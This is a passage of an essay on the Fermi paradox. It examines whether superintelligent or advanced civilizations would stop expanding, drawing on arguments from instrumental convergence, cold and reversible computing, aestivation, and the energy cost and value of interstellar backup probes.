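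In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a different result even when an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. We have no reason to expect it to like one possible history of the world more than another, and learning how much it likes one history tells us nothing about how much it likes any other. He proves that, given any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, the chance that it prefers launching a probe to not launching one is one half.

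Gallow's result differs from that of Turner and colleagues partly because his agent can care about which action it took, as well as the states that action leads to. In their model, an action matters only because of the states it leads to. Gallow's agent may, for example, want to calculate digits of pi and not want to be interrupted, even if the interruption would let it calculate more digits later.

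Gallow does find some biases when the agent has three or more options. The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. In one example with three actions, it has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable action, and about 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. A new and disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending itself than by staying alive.

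The bias towards preserving desires supports Bostrom's claim that agents would tend to preserve their goals. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a recent paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. If so, an agent could abandon its goal halfway through colonizing a galaxy without making a mistake in reasoning, though something would still have to cause it to do so.

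If desires are random, as Gallow assumes, it is also very unlikely that all advanced minds stop expanding. He proves that an agent with *n* options chooses any particular one with a probability of at least (1/2)^(*n* − 1), which is 12.5% for four options. If unlimited expansion is one of those four, and 100 agents have independent, random desires, the chance that none of them chooses expansion is less than two in a million. So random desires cannot explain why every agent would stop, even if most agents do not share the goal of acquiring resources.

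Advanced minds probably wouldn't have random desires. Bostrom suggests we might predict a superintelligence's behaviour from what its designers wanted, or from the motives of the living being it was copied from. He thinks evolved aliens might well care about food, injury and offspring. A mind that inherited a wish for many descendants would have a use for more stars, but one that wanted a quiet life might not. Nobody knows which inherited goals are common, because humans are the only technological species anyone has studied.

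### From a reason to a decisive reason

Resources can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources either, because that would delay the delivery.

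A common reply is that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is only partly convincing. Launching a small probe takes a tiny amount of energy compared with the output of a star, whatever the agent wants. But the agent might also object to the launch for other reasons that better engineering wouldn't remove.

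In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin breaks Bostrom's argument into two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin accepts the first premise but argues that whether the second is true depends on what "promotes" means.

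On the most obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would. Doing nothing can't be the baseline in every case. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. He therefore considers a version in which an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative.

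Suppose an agent wants its mosaic to survive for a million years. The mosaic has a 10% chance of surviving if the agent does nothing, 95% if it builds defences from a few asteroids, and 94% if it tries to take over the galaxy, which is slightly riskier than building defences because its probes might turn against it. Trying to take over the galaxy promotes the agent's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with building local defences. Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports Bostrom's argument. He also thinks that any convergent reasons agents have to acquire extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak.

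But a weak reason can be decisive if nothing opposes it. If taking over the galaxy raised the chance of survival from 95% to 96%, an agent that cared only about survival would do it. To predict what the agent will do, we have to compare its options, and whether we say that the best one "promotes" its goal doesn't affect the prediction.

Philosophers also disagree about whether wanting something always gives an agent a reason to do what would achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts theories on which reasons come from desires with theories on which they come from what is valuable. If reasons come from what is valuable, a paperclip maximizer might have no good reason to take over a galaxy, because the paperclips are worthless, but it could still be consistent in doing so. An argument that expansion is unjustified therefore doesn't show that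 a capable agent would stop expanding.

### Which agents would still halt?

Instrumental convergence gives an agent the strongest reason to acquire its first few extra resources. An agent that mainly wants to survive, for example, may need only about 16 small backups around other stars. Bostrom's argument that it should continue depends on the agent giving up almost nothing to acquire each further star. An agent that built its probes to stop after 16 copies would have no reason to remove the limit unless it valued the 17th copy more than whatever making that copy might use up or put at risk.

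An agent whose goal has an upper limit can therefore stop expanding if it has any reason not to continue, and so can an agent with an unlimited goal if it strongly objects to expansion itself. Either might also stop if transport used too many resources, but that would have to remain true even after a superintelligence had spent millions of years improving its technology.

Whether an agent has a reason to acquire more resources can also depend on its attitude to risk. In expected utility theory, this attitude depends on how quickly additional resources lose value for the agent. Suppose an agent controls one star and could try to take over the hundred billion stars in its galaxy, but failure would leave it with almost nothing. An agent that values every star equally should try even if it is nearly certain to fail.

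The agent whose utility rises by 1 each time its number of mosaics doubles is more cautious, because gaining the whole galaxy would raise its utility only from about 101 to about 137. If failure would leave it with a single mosaic, and so a utility of 0, it should try for the galaxy only when the chance of failure is below about 26%. The agent that wants just one mosaic, and has only a one-in-a-million doubt left about it, should not try if the chance of destroying that mosaic is greater than one in a million.

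But staying at home is risky too. Suppose the cautious agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its mosaic to a rival or a natural disaster, and a network of distant defences would remove that danger. The agent should build the network if doing so adds a risk smaller than one in a thousand.

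## Could efficient computation make more stars useless, or worth leaving until later?

An agent has an instrumental reason to acquire another star only if the star would be useful to it. Some writers argue that distant stars are of little use to minds that mainly compute, because such minds work best in a small, dense or cold place. Others argue that a star will support far more computation once the universe has cooled, so it makes sense to leave the star unused until then.

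### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart holds that advanced civilizations everywhere move into "inner space", where they compute with ever smaller, denser and more efficient machinery until they reach something like a black hole (Messerly 2016, *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*). Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, recalls first presenting the idea to academics at a Royal Society conference in 2010. He then developed it in his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*.

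Smart calls this trend "STEM compression", after space, time, energy and matter. An article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, connects it with the Barrow scale, which ranks civilizations by the size of the smallest things they can manipulate. A civilization could move up this scale while its territory shrank.

Smart expects every civilization to do this because he thinks the universe develops somewhat as an embryo does: most events are unpredictable, but a few outcomes are as regular as the features identical twins share. *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (Mind Matters, 2020) quotes him as saying that civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", and very rare. He still expects young civilizations to produce brief broadcasts and some subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies.

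The comparison between civilizations and embryos is weak. Twins grow up alike because they share genes shaped by natural selection over many generations. We know of nothing that plays the same role for civilizations on different planets, even though they share the laws of physics, and nobody has watched one reach the end of its development. If small computers are better, that is a more promising reason to expect minds to turn inward instead of expanding.

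A civilization that turns inward could still use a lot of energy. Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, argues that black holes attract advanced intelligence, and suggests that some known X-ray binaries might be civilizations. In an X-ray binary, a dense object such as a black hole pulls gas off a companion star, and the gas heats up until it emits X-rays. These civilizations would be at the inward limit of the Barrow scale but would still use energy on the scale of a star.

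### How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek's argument for keeping a mind small. A computer running at 10 gigahertz takes ten billion steps per second, and light travels only about 3 centimetres between steps. If two parts of a mind need up-to-date information from each other at every step, they can't be much further apart than that.

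Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so a mind with parts in both places would go through about 5 trillion steps before a message from one part reached the other. If one part were at the nearest other star, the delay would be more than four years. Wilczek concludes that advanced minds would "expand inward, to achieve speed and integration", as Rough Type's *AI* quotes him. He also thinks the best quantum computers work in cold, dark places, since heat and light disturb them. The most advanced civilizations might therefore be small, inconspicuous and far from any star.

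Light delay limits the size of a mind only if its parts must stay synchronized. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, distinguish goals that an agent can divide among many separate computers from goals that require the whole system to update before each new step. An agent that wants the best possible mosaic can give each computer a different set of designs to compare. The computers need to report only their best results, so it hardly matters if a report takes a century to arrive. An agent that wants as many happy minds as possible doesn't need those minds to communicate at all.

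Such agents benefit from a second efficient computer around another star. The two can't think as one mind, but together they can check twice as many designs or run twice as many happy lives. The second computer is useless only to an agent that wants to run a single chain of calculation, where each step needs the result of the one before, and that agent couldn't use a second computer nearby either.

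A mind could also accept the delay in messages between stars and think more slowly. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) notes that a digital mind can change its sense of time by changing the speed of its hardware. If it ran at a millionth of its normal speed, an exchange of messages with the nearest star would seem to take less than five minutes. The same paper notes that small, slow probes could carry whole populations between the stars and be almost impossible to detect. So the miniaturization that supposedly keeps advanced minds at home would also make travel easier.

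One reader of the Centauri Dreams article objects that a compact brain can still have a large body. A mind the size of a pea could own collectors, mines and defences around a thousand stars, as long as it didn't need to steer them from moment to moment.

### The city-state

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) compares two simple models of an advanced civilization. The "empire-state" keeps spreading and using more resources. The "city-state" stays compact and tries to make the best use of the resources it has, because signal delays, limited bandwidth and noise make a larger civilization less efficient. *Fermi's Paradox* groups the city-state model with Smart's and several other proposals for compact civilizations.

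Like Rees and Livio, Ćirković thinks that post-biological agents would lose most of the motives for expansion that evolution gave living things. He also thinks that perfectionists would rather shape a digital world, which they can change however they like, than a physical one. Post-biological agents could also live on local resources for a very long time. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of the white dwarf, neutron star or black hole that remains is a source of at least ten times as much energy.

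He adds that efficient civilizations are hard to see, much as a well-designed street lamp sends little light into the sky. Efficiency does reduce the energy that escapes unused. But Ćirković's civilizations can use all the energy of their home systems, and even the most efficient use produces waste heat that a distant astronomer might notice.

Efficiency also does not determine how much a civilization wants. A family that insulates its house may use the energy it saves to heat more rooms, if it wants more warm rooms. Ćirković's case against empires therefore relies on his account of what post-biological agents want. His model allows some activity beyond home. City-states might bring back resources from nearby systems, which halting in the strict sense would rule out, and he expects them to monitor the galaxy closely with tiny probes.

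### How much energy does it take to erase a bit?

The argument for cold computers is based on Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give up as heat when it erases one bit of information. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the limit from the conservation of energy and the rule that total entropy never decreases. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For *W* equally likely states, it is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

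1. Before the erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is *k* ln 2.
2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Only one state is now possible, and its entropy is *k* ln 1, which is zero.
3. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. So *Q*/*T* must be at least *k* ln 2, which gives

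*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature (about 300 kelvin) and at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature, and 100 times as many in deep space.

### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, use this limit to predict where advanced civilizations will go. A large solid object in interstellar space gets nearly all its heat from starlight, which is weaker further from the galactic centre. Beyond most of the stars, the object's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the centre. A computer four times as far away would have half the absolute temperature and could process twice as many bits with each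 joule. The improvement ends at about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

Some gas clouds closer to the galactic center are almost as cold, at about 10 kelvin, but they last only about a million years, and massive stars form inside them. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect civilizations to migrate to the outskirts of the galaxy, travelling slowly as compact stores of information and stopping where matter became too scarce. The longer they stayed, the more computation they would gain for the energy used on the journey.

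This idea assumes that advanced civilizations try to process information as efficiently as possible, which Ćirković and Bradbury call the most controversial of their eight assumptions. They argue that a civilization would want the greatest computing capacity and efficiency whether it sought pleasure or great achievements. But a civilization that wants more capacity also wants more fuel. The number of bits it can erase is its stock of energy divided by *kT* ln 2. Moving from 9 to 3 kelvin triples this number, and so does tripling the stock. At 3 kelvin, each extra tonne of fuel lets the civilization erase three times as many bits as at 9 kelvin, so it has a stronger reason to go back for it.

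Ćirković and Bradbury assume that moving anything large between stars will always be slow and use a lot of resources, and that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will remain difficult. If they are right, fetching fuel from the inner galaxy may not be worthwhile. But the advantages of cold computing are not evidence for either assumption.

### Computers that rarely erase anything

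Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover the inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to run any calculation this way. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that reversible computers may soon power AI.

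Jacob Cannell's post on the forum LessWrong, *Resolving the Fermi Paradox*, uses reversible computing to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. Cannell argues that advanced minds would be cold, dark and very efficient. If a mind needs hardly any energy, it gains little from enclosing a star, and the star's heat may even be a nuisance.

Reversible computing still takes some energy, because correcting errors means erasing bits. Bennett and colleagues add that driving a calculation forwards loses energy to a kind of friction, and that the loss per step halves if the step takes twice as long. Cold may also matter less than Cannell's picture suggests. In a mailing-list message, *for the fermi paradox fans* (2014), the economist Robin Hanson argues that engineers can design a reversible computer to tolerate the thermal noise in its moving charges. He thinks most of the other noise comes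 from cosmic rays, which the computer could handle by running large parts of a calculation in several places and using the majority answer.

Matter would still have value even if energy were almost worthless, because memory and processors are made of it. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that 10⁴³ kilograms of matter could store at most about 10⁶⁹ bits, or 10²⁶ bits per kilogram, so twice the matter could store twice as much. An agent with twice as many processors could also run each at half speed, doing the same amount of work overall while losing half as much energy to friction.

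Readers of Cannell's post objected that he had not shown why a civilization would build only a few cold brains instead of many. He accepted that gathering asteroids into larger computers might be worthwhile, and that a civilization would forgo expansion entirely only if turning inward were very easy or quick. He thought that improving computers would bring much larger gains than colonizing space until computers reached their physical limits. That explains why a civilization might delay expansion while its technology was still advancing. But a superintelligence might reach those limits in far less time than it takes to cross a galaxy, and would then have to look elsewhere for further gains.

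### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues take the preference for cold much further. The expansion of the universe stretches the background radiation and cools it, so an agent that saves its energy will be able to erase more bits with it later. Eventually the cooling stops, because the accelerating expansion produces a very faint radiation of its own, with a constant temperature of about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background reaches this temperature in roughly 1.4 trillion years. The energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature, so the possible gain is

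3 ÷ (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

If an agent waited until the universe reached its final temperature and could turn the whole mass of the Earth into energy, it could erase about 100 times as many bits as it could by using all the mass in the observable universe today. This is a theoretical maximum. At that temperature, even a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, since further cooling would no longer make errors rarer. The background radiation will get that cold in about 270 billion years, when an agent could erase about 300 million times as many bits with the same energy as it could today.

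They also mention in a footnote that the largest black holes are already far colder than the cosmic microwave background. A black hole with the mass of a billion Suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. An agent that could release its waste heat into one could in principle get much of the gain now, without waiting for the universe to cool.

To explain the Fermi paradox by waiting, or aestivation, they make six assumptions:

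1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that their members act together.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations choose to wait.
6. Waiting is largely invisible.

Under the second assumption, these agents expand before they wait. Sandberg and colleagues accept instrumental convergence. They note that a civilization could also wait at home, but that this would not explain the silence, because a less patient civilization could still expand through the rest of the galaxy.

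Waiting also takes patience. An agent that values everything 1% less for each year of delay would not wait 7,000 years for a 10³⁰-fold gain. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an agent could hibernate and experience the wait as an instant. This works for an agent that cares how long a delay feels, but hibernating doesn't reduce the risk of losing its resources in the meantime. If the chance of losing everything is the same each year, it must be below about one in 20 billion per year for a 10³⁰-fold gain to be worth a wait of 1.4 trillion years.

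The agent therefore has to guard its stock. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it would leave autonomous machines on watch, with spare copies in case some failed. The machines would stop its own members from starting early, and stop invaders and younger civilizations from using up resources. They might ban the launch of self-copying probes. If two mature civilizations of similar size met, each could deter the other by threatening to destroy whatever an invader hoped to capture.

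If Earth were inside such a territory, the guards would have let humanity develop until now, but would eventually have to limit human technology or include humanity in their arrangements. Nothing humans have done in space so far would test this. The guards might be too small to notice, but an agent that polices a galaxy has already taken control of it.

### Can an agent compute now and still get the gain?

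Bennett and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't have to wait. They say it needs negentropy to erase bits. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of memory at any time, however warm the sky is.

Suppose an agent has a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water. Heat flowing from the hot tank to the cold one can drive an engine, and the engine can power a machine that erases the agent's memory and moves the entropy into the cold tank. This can go on until both tanks are equally warm. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the tanks started from equal temperature, so waiting for the sky to cool would not increase it. The universe is full of systems like this, such as hot stars surrounded by cold planets.

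The agent also loses nothing later by using the tanks now. If they are well insulated, all their energy is still there as heat, apart from what the agent has used for other work. Once the sky is extremely cold, the agent can run another engine between the lukewarm tanks and the sky, and still collect the late gain. Bennett and colleagues claim that erasing bits today need not reduce the number the agent can erase in the far future, so it has no reason to be idle. They do not claim that it could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits today.

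Sandberg and colleagues reached a different result because they assumed that the agent's store of energy can supply work but can't absorb entropy. The agent therefore has to release all its entropy into the sky, and doing so takes more energy while the sky is warm. Bennett and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because most ordinary matter can absorb a lot of entropy.

Waiting does help once the tanks are equally warm and the agent can use only the temperature difference between them and the sky. The number of bits it can then erase is proportional to *x* − 1 − ln *x*, where *x* is the temperature of the tanks divided by that of the sky. With the tanks at 300 kelvin, the formula gives about 94 if the sky is at 3 kelvin, and about 9,990 if the agent waits until the sky is at 0.03 kelvin. An agent that starts at once cools its tanks to 3 kelvin. It can't make up the difference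 later by using each small drop in the sky's temperature, because the formula gives only 0.00005 when the tanks are 1% warmer than the sky.

Even then, the agent can instead build a large insulated container, containing only background radiation at 3 kelvin, and use it as a new cold tank. Heat put into the container stays under the agent's control instead of being permanently lost to the open sky. The agent can repeat this as long as it can find matter to build containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after an agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and fully exploited it. Until then, the cooling of the sky is an extra reason to acquire matter, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to make galaxy-scale art and loses some energy to friction.

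Anders Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues warn that their own model is crude, because it treats the expanding universe as a bath of radiation that simply gets colder. A more realistic model might undermine both the original argument and their objection. For now, though, their objection removes the main reason to stay idle and strengthens the case for expansion.

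An agent that followed Bennett and colleagues' advice might not glow in the infrared, since it would try to keep its heat. But it would also want to stop starlight escaping, so stars would fade from view as it took control of them. Bennett and colleagues add, apparently half in jest, that dark matter might be matter that someone has stored, with a few stars left shining as a public art project.

### Stars that burn while the agent waits

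Suppose Bennett and colleagues are wrong and an agent does better to wait. It then has a reason to save its fuel, which stars are burning all the time. If the agent put the stars out, or collected their light for later, astronomers should be able to see the difference.

Sandberg and colleagues agree that this would be rational if stars wasted much of their mass, and that observations rule it out, at least on a large scale. But they reply that a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its life. An agent that can turn any matter into energy could let the star burn out and still have more than 99.9% of that mass-energy. They suggest extracting energy from black holes as one way to do this.

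An agent that had to rely on fusion would be much worse off. Hydrogen is the best fuel for fusion, and today it makes up roughly three-quarters of ordinary matter by mass. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this share will fall to about 20% over roughly a trillion years. By the time the agent woke in a cold universe, stars would have burned most of its fuel.

Even a loss of 0.07% may be worth preventing. For the Sun, that is about 226 Earth masses, and on Sandberg and colleagues' own figures a single Earth mass could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today. They say ignoring a loss makes sense only if preventing it would use up far more than it saved. A swarm of collectors a millimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly a seventh of the Earth's mass in rock, which the agent could reuse afterwards. Storing the captured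 energy for a trillion years may be harder, but unless it is impossible, an agent with an unlimited goal should build the collectors rather than let the stars shine.

Stars are only one source of loss. About 2.5% of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes. The agent could still extract energy from them, but it could no longer build with the matter. It could prevent this by seeding gas clouds with dust so that they broke up into smaller stars, but astronomers would notice the shortage of bright blue stars. Galaxy collisions also fling gas and stars into empty space. Steering a galaxy clear of a collision over a billion years might release as much light as 500 trillion Suns.

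The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an agent that wants as much matter as possible has to collect it before it goes dormant. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization could increase the mass of its supercluster by a factor of about 2,700 by sending matter home from further away, if it could use every kind of matter, including dark matter. This work would be conspicuous, and astronomers see nothing like it. Sandberg and colleagues therefore conclude that any waiting civilizations nearby either have no interest in anything outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind if parts of their territory lose contact forever.

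### Which premises lead to halting?

An agent that wants as much computation as possible can always use another star. More efficient machines let it do more with that star, and light delay only means that the computers there must work on their own. For such an agent, cold or compact computing leads at most to a small home with outposts that supply and defend it. Ivliev similarly argues that a civilization could place backups around other stars even if it did nearly all its computing at home.

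Efficiency can lead an agent to really halt if it wants only a limited amount of computation. Suppose it needs to erase 3 × 10⁶⁶ bits to finish its work. At room temperature, this would take the lifetime light output of about 70 Sun-like stars. At 3 kelvin, it would take less than the lifetime output of one. The agent could finish at home, and would then halt if it had a reason to stop checking its results. An agent that values only the thoughts of one fast, closely integrated mind could also halt once it had enough matter nearby to run that mind for as long as it wanted. A civilization that reached the end of Smart's path and left no machines behind would halt too, but nobody knows whether physics allows anything to live in a black hole or leave the universe through one.

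Waiting for the universe to cool only delays the use of resources. The agents that Sandberg and colleagues describe would finish expanding before they went to sleep, and even those content with a temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvin would wait about 270 billion years before using what they had acquired.

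## Would a rational civilization reject expansion as wasteful or dangerous?

A civilization that could use the resources of other stars might still decide that reaching them isn't worth the trouble or the danger. In 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov and Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, disagreed about what would happen if such a civilization left this decision to AI.

### Popov's rational planner

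Popov's article, "AI rationality as an explanation of the Fermi paradox", appeared in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilizations grow too complex for their members to make the largest decisions well, and hand more of these decisions to AI. If the main motives for galactic expansion are prestige and romance, a rational planner will reject the project. The news site Universe Today adds conquest to the motives that Popov's AI would reject.

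Ivliev finds an earlier version of the idea in a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who thought the technologies needed to expand into space could change people's motives for going there. Albrecht also warned that humans might end up as passengers in systems they had created.

Popov's conclusion depends on what the civilization wants, as well as on how well its AI reasons. In decision theory, wanting prestige is not in itself irrational. If a civilization wanted above all to be admired across the galaxy, a rational planner would look for the most efficient way to win that admiration, and might recommend self-copying monuments. The planner would reject the project if prestige were only a means to another goal, such as a government's wish to impress its own citizens. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, by which time the government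 would be gone. AI advice would therefore prevent only expansion that didn't serve the civilization's goals.

Ivliev agrees that AI would discourage prestige projects, but replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and that several common goals favour sending something to other stars. A civilization might want to survive a disaster at home, preserve its knowledge and its species, study living worlds up close, run computers in several places, or keep its options open. None of these requires an empire, and he thinks it is harder to explain why a rational AI would refuse to make backups than why it would refuse to build one.

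### How much energy does a probe need?

Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe travels at 1% of the speed of light, or 3 million metres per second, so its kinetic energy is

½*mv*² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so it uses the energy needed for one probe in a little over two seconds. Ivliev estimates that about 10,000 stellar systems lie within 100 light-years. Sending a probe to each would take less energy than humanity uses in seven hours, and he suggests spreading the launches over 10,000 years.

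A real launch would take more energy than this, because a rocket that stops at its destination has to carry fuel for slowing down, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. If its exhaust leaves at 1% of the speed of light, the rocket must weigh about 7.4 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that arrives, so a 10-kilogram probe needs 64 kilograms of fuel. Expelling this fuel takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ joules, over six times Ivliev's figure. If the engines and power supply wasted 99% of the energy, the total would be 2.9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 25 minutes of humanity's energy use.

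Ten kilograms may also be too little for a machine that has to mine an asteroid and build copies of itself. A 500-tonne machine with the same wasteful engine would take 50,000 times as much energy, or as much as humanity uses in 2.4 years. That would be an enormous project for humanity today, but a civilization that collected a millionth of the Sun's output would gather the energy in about four seconds.

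In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg consider a much larger project, in which a civilization takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors and uses the power to launch self-copying probes at every galaxy it can reach. The launchers stay at home, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down. They estimate that the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output, which is less than a ten-trillionth of what the Sun emits over its life. A civilization that collected only a millionth of its star's light could gather the same energy in about 700 years, and the star would fade far too little for a distant astronomer to notice.

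These projects would therefore waste little energy if the machines worked. The probes would have to last for thousands of years between stars, or millions between galaxies, and then repair themselves without help. Ivliev applies his argument only to civilizations with industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. A civilization that never reached it might stay at home because it was unable to expand.

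### When is a backup worth sending?

Ivliev gives a condition for when sending backups is rational:

*pV* > *c*

Here *V* is the value the civilization places on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and living things, *p* is the probability per billion years that a disaster in one place would destroy a civilization without backups, and *c* is the fraction of the civilization's energy that the backups would use. Ivliev concludes that, because *c* is tiny, a cautious civilization would favour some backups as long as *p* is nonzero and *V* is finite.

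The condition overstates the value of backups because it assumes they remove the whole risk, when they could remove only part of it. Suppose a civilization has a 10% chance of destruction over the next million years. Four percentage points come from disasters at home, such as an asteroid impact, and six come from wars or AI failures that would also reach the backups. If backups would save the civilization from three-quarters of the disasters at home, they reduce the total risk from 10% to 7%, so they are worth 0.03*V* instead of 0.1*V*.

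The two sides of Ivliev's condition also have different units, since *V* is an amount of value and *c* is a share of energy. Doubling every utility changes nothing about what a civilization prefers, but it would double *pV* and leave *c* the same. To compare them, we can replace *c* with *C*, the value the civilization would get from using the same resources for something else. The condition becomes

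(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*V* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the risk without backups and *p*₁ is the risk with them, over the same period. If *V* is 1 and *C* is one-millionth, the backups in the example are worth 30,000 times what the civilization gives up for them. Ivliev's conclusion easily survives the correction in this case.

But *p*₁ must also include any new dangers that the backups create. If there were a 5% chance that the probes would develop into a deadly rival, the total risk would rise from 7% to 12%, which is higher than it was without them. The civilization should then send nothing, even if the probes took no resources. So it has to work out whether backups would make it safer, however little energy they need.

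The value of backups also depends on what they would save. An archive around another star doesn't rescue anyone who dies at home, so a civilization that cares mostly about its living members would gain little from one. It would gain more if it wanted its mathematics to survive, provided that someone eventually reads the archive.

Ivliev argues that a civilization could rationally devote everything to computing at home only if disaster were impossible or it placed no value on the long term. But Ivliev does not account for backups within the civilization's own planetary system. Copies on icy bodies beyond the outermost planet could survive an impact on the home world and would be only hours away by radio. Interstellar backups would add protection mainly against disasters that reached the whole system, which are probably rarer. Sending them could still be worthwhile because it takes so little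 energy, but it might reduce the risk by much less than *p*.

### How many backups are enough?

Each additional backup adds less value than the one before. Suppose the whole 10% risk comes from disasters at home, and each interstellar backup independently has a 90% chance of restoring the civilization afterwards. One backup reduces the risk to 1%, a second to 0.1%, and a third to 0.01%. If each backup uses resources worth a billionth of *V*, the eighth is worth sending because it adds nine billionths of *V*. The ninth adds only nine ten-billionths, which is less than it uses, so the civilization should stop at eight.

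A larger chance of failure, or failures that tend to happen together, would raise this number. Even so, a civilization that sent probes only as insurance might expand to a few nearby stars and then stop. Its machines would then never reach the Solar System unless it was close by.

A curious civilization could expand much further. Every living world may contain something new, so the ten-thousandth visit could teach it almost as much as the first. Ivliev imagines each probe building two or three more from local materials. If 10,000 probes each built three copies, and every copy did the same, the eleventh generation would contain more than a billion probes. He estimates that the total number of probes would reach between a million and a billion within a few million years. A civilization with large telescopes might learn enough without sending probes, though Ivliev expects better telescopes to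 make probes more useful by showing which planets are worth visiting.

This kind of expansion would be hard to rule out. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System has yet to be searched for probes. AI models have already found debris from human missions in images of the Moon, and the article raises the question of what else they might find. Ivliev accepts that small, inactive machines could be present but unnoticed, but thinks the simpler explanation is that no old civilization capable of sending them arose within reach.

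### Growth that cannot continue

Some arguments for restraint concern the pace of expansion. In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox. They questioned whether civilizations can keep growing exponentially, because such growth is hard to sustain on Earth. A civilization that grew too fast might collapse, and one that lasted might grow slowly or not at all.

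Exponential growth in energy use must end. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. At 1% growth a year, that would match the Sun's output in about 3,100 years and the whole galaxy's in about 5,600. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no fleet could gather resources fast enough to sustain that growth.

A civilization could still expand at a steady speed. If stars were evenly spread in all directions, its territory would grow with the cube of time, so its yearly growth would be about 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.003% after 100,000. A society that needed 1% growth to stay stable would fail long before then, but one that could live with slower growth would not. Even the slow colonists in Wright and colleagues' calculation could fill the galaxy. The sustainability solution therefore gives good reason to doubt rapid expansion, but much weaker reason to doubt expansion of any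 kind. Ivliev suggests that slow, quiet expansion may be the sustainable form.

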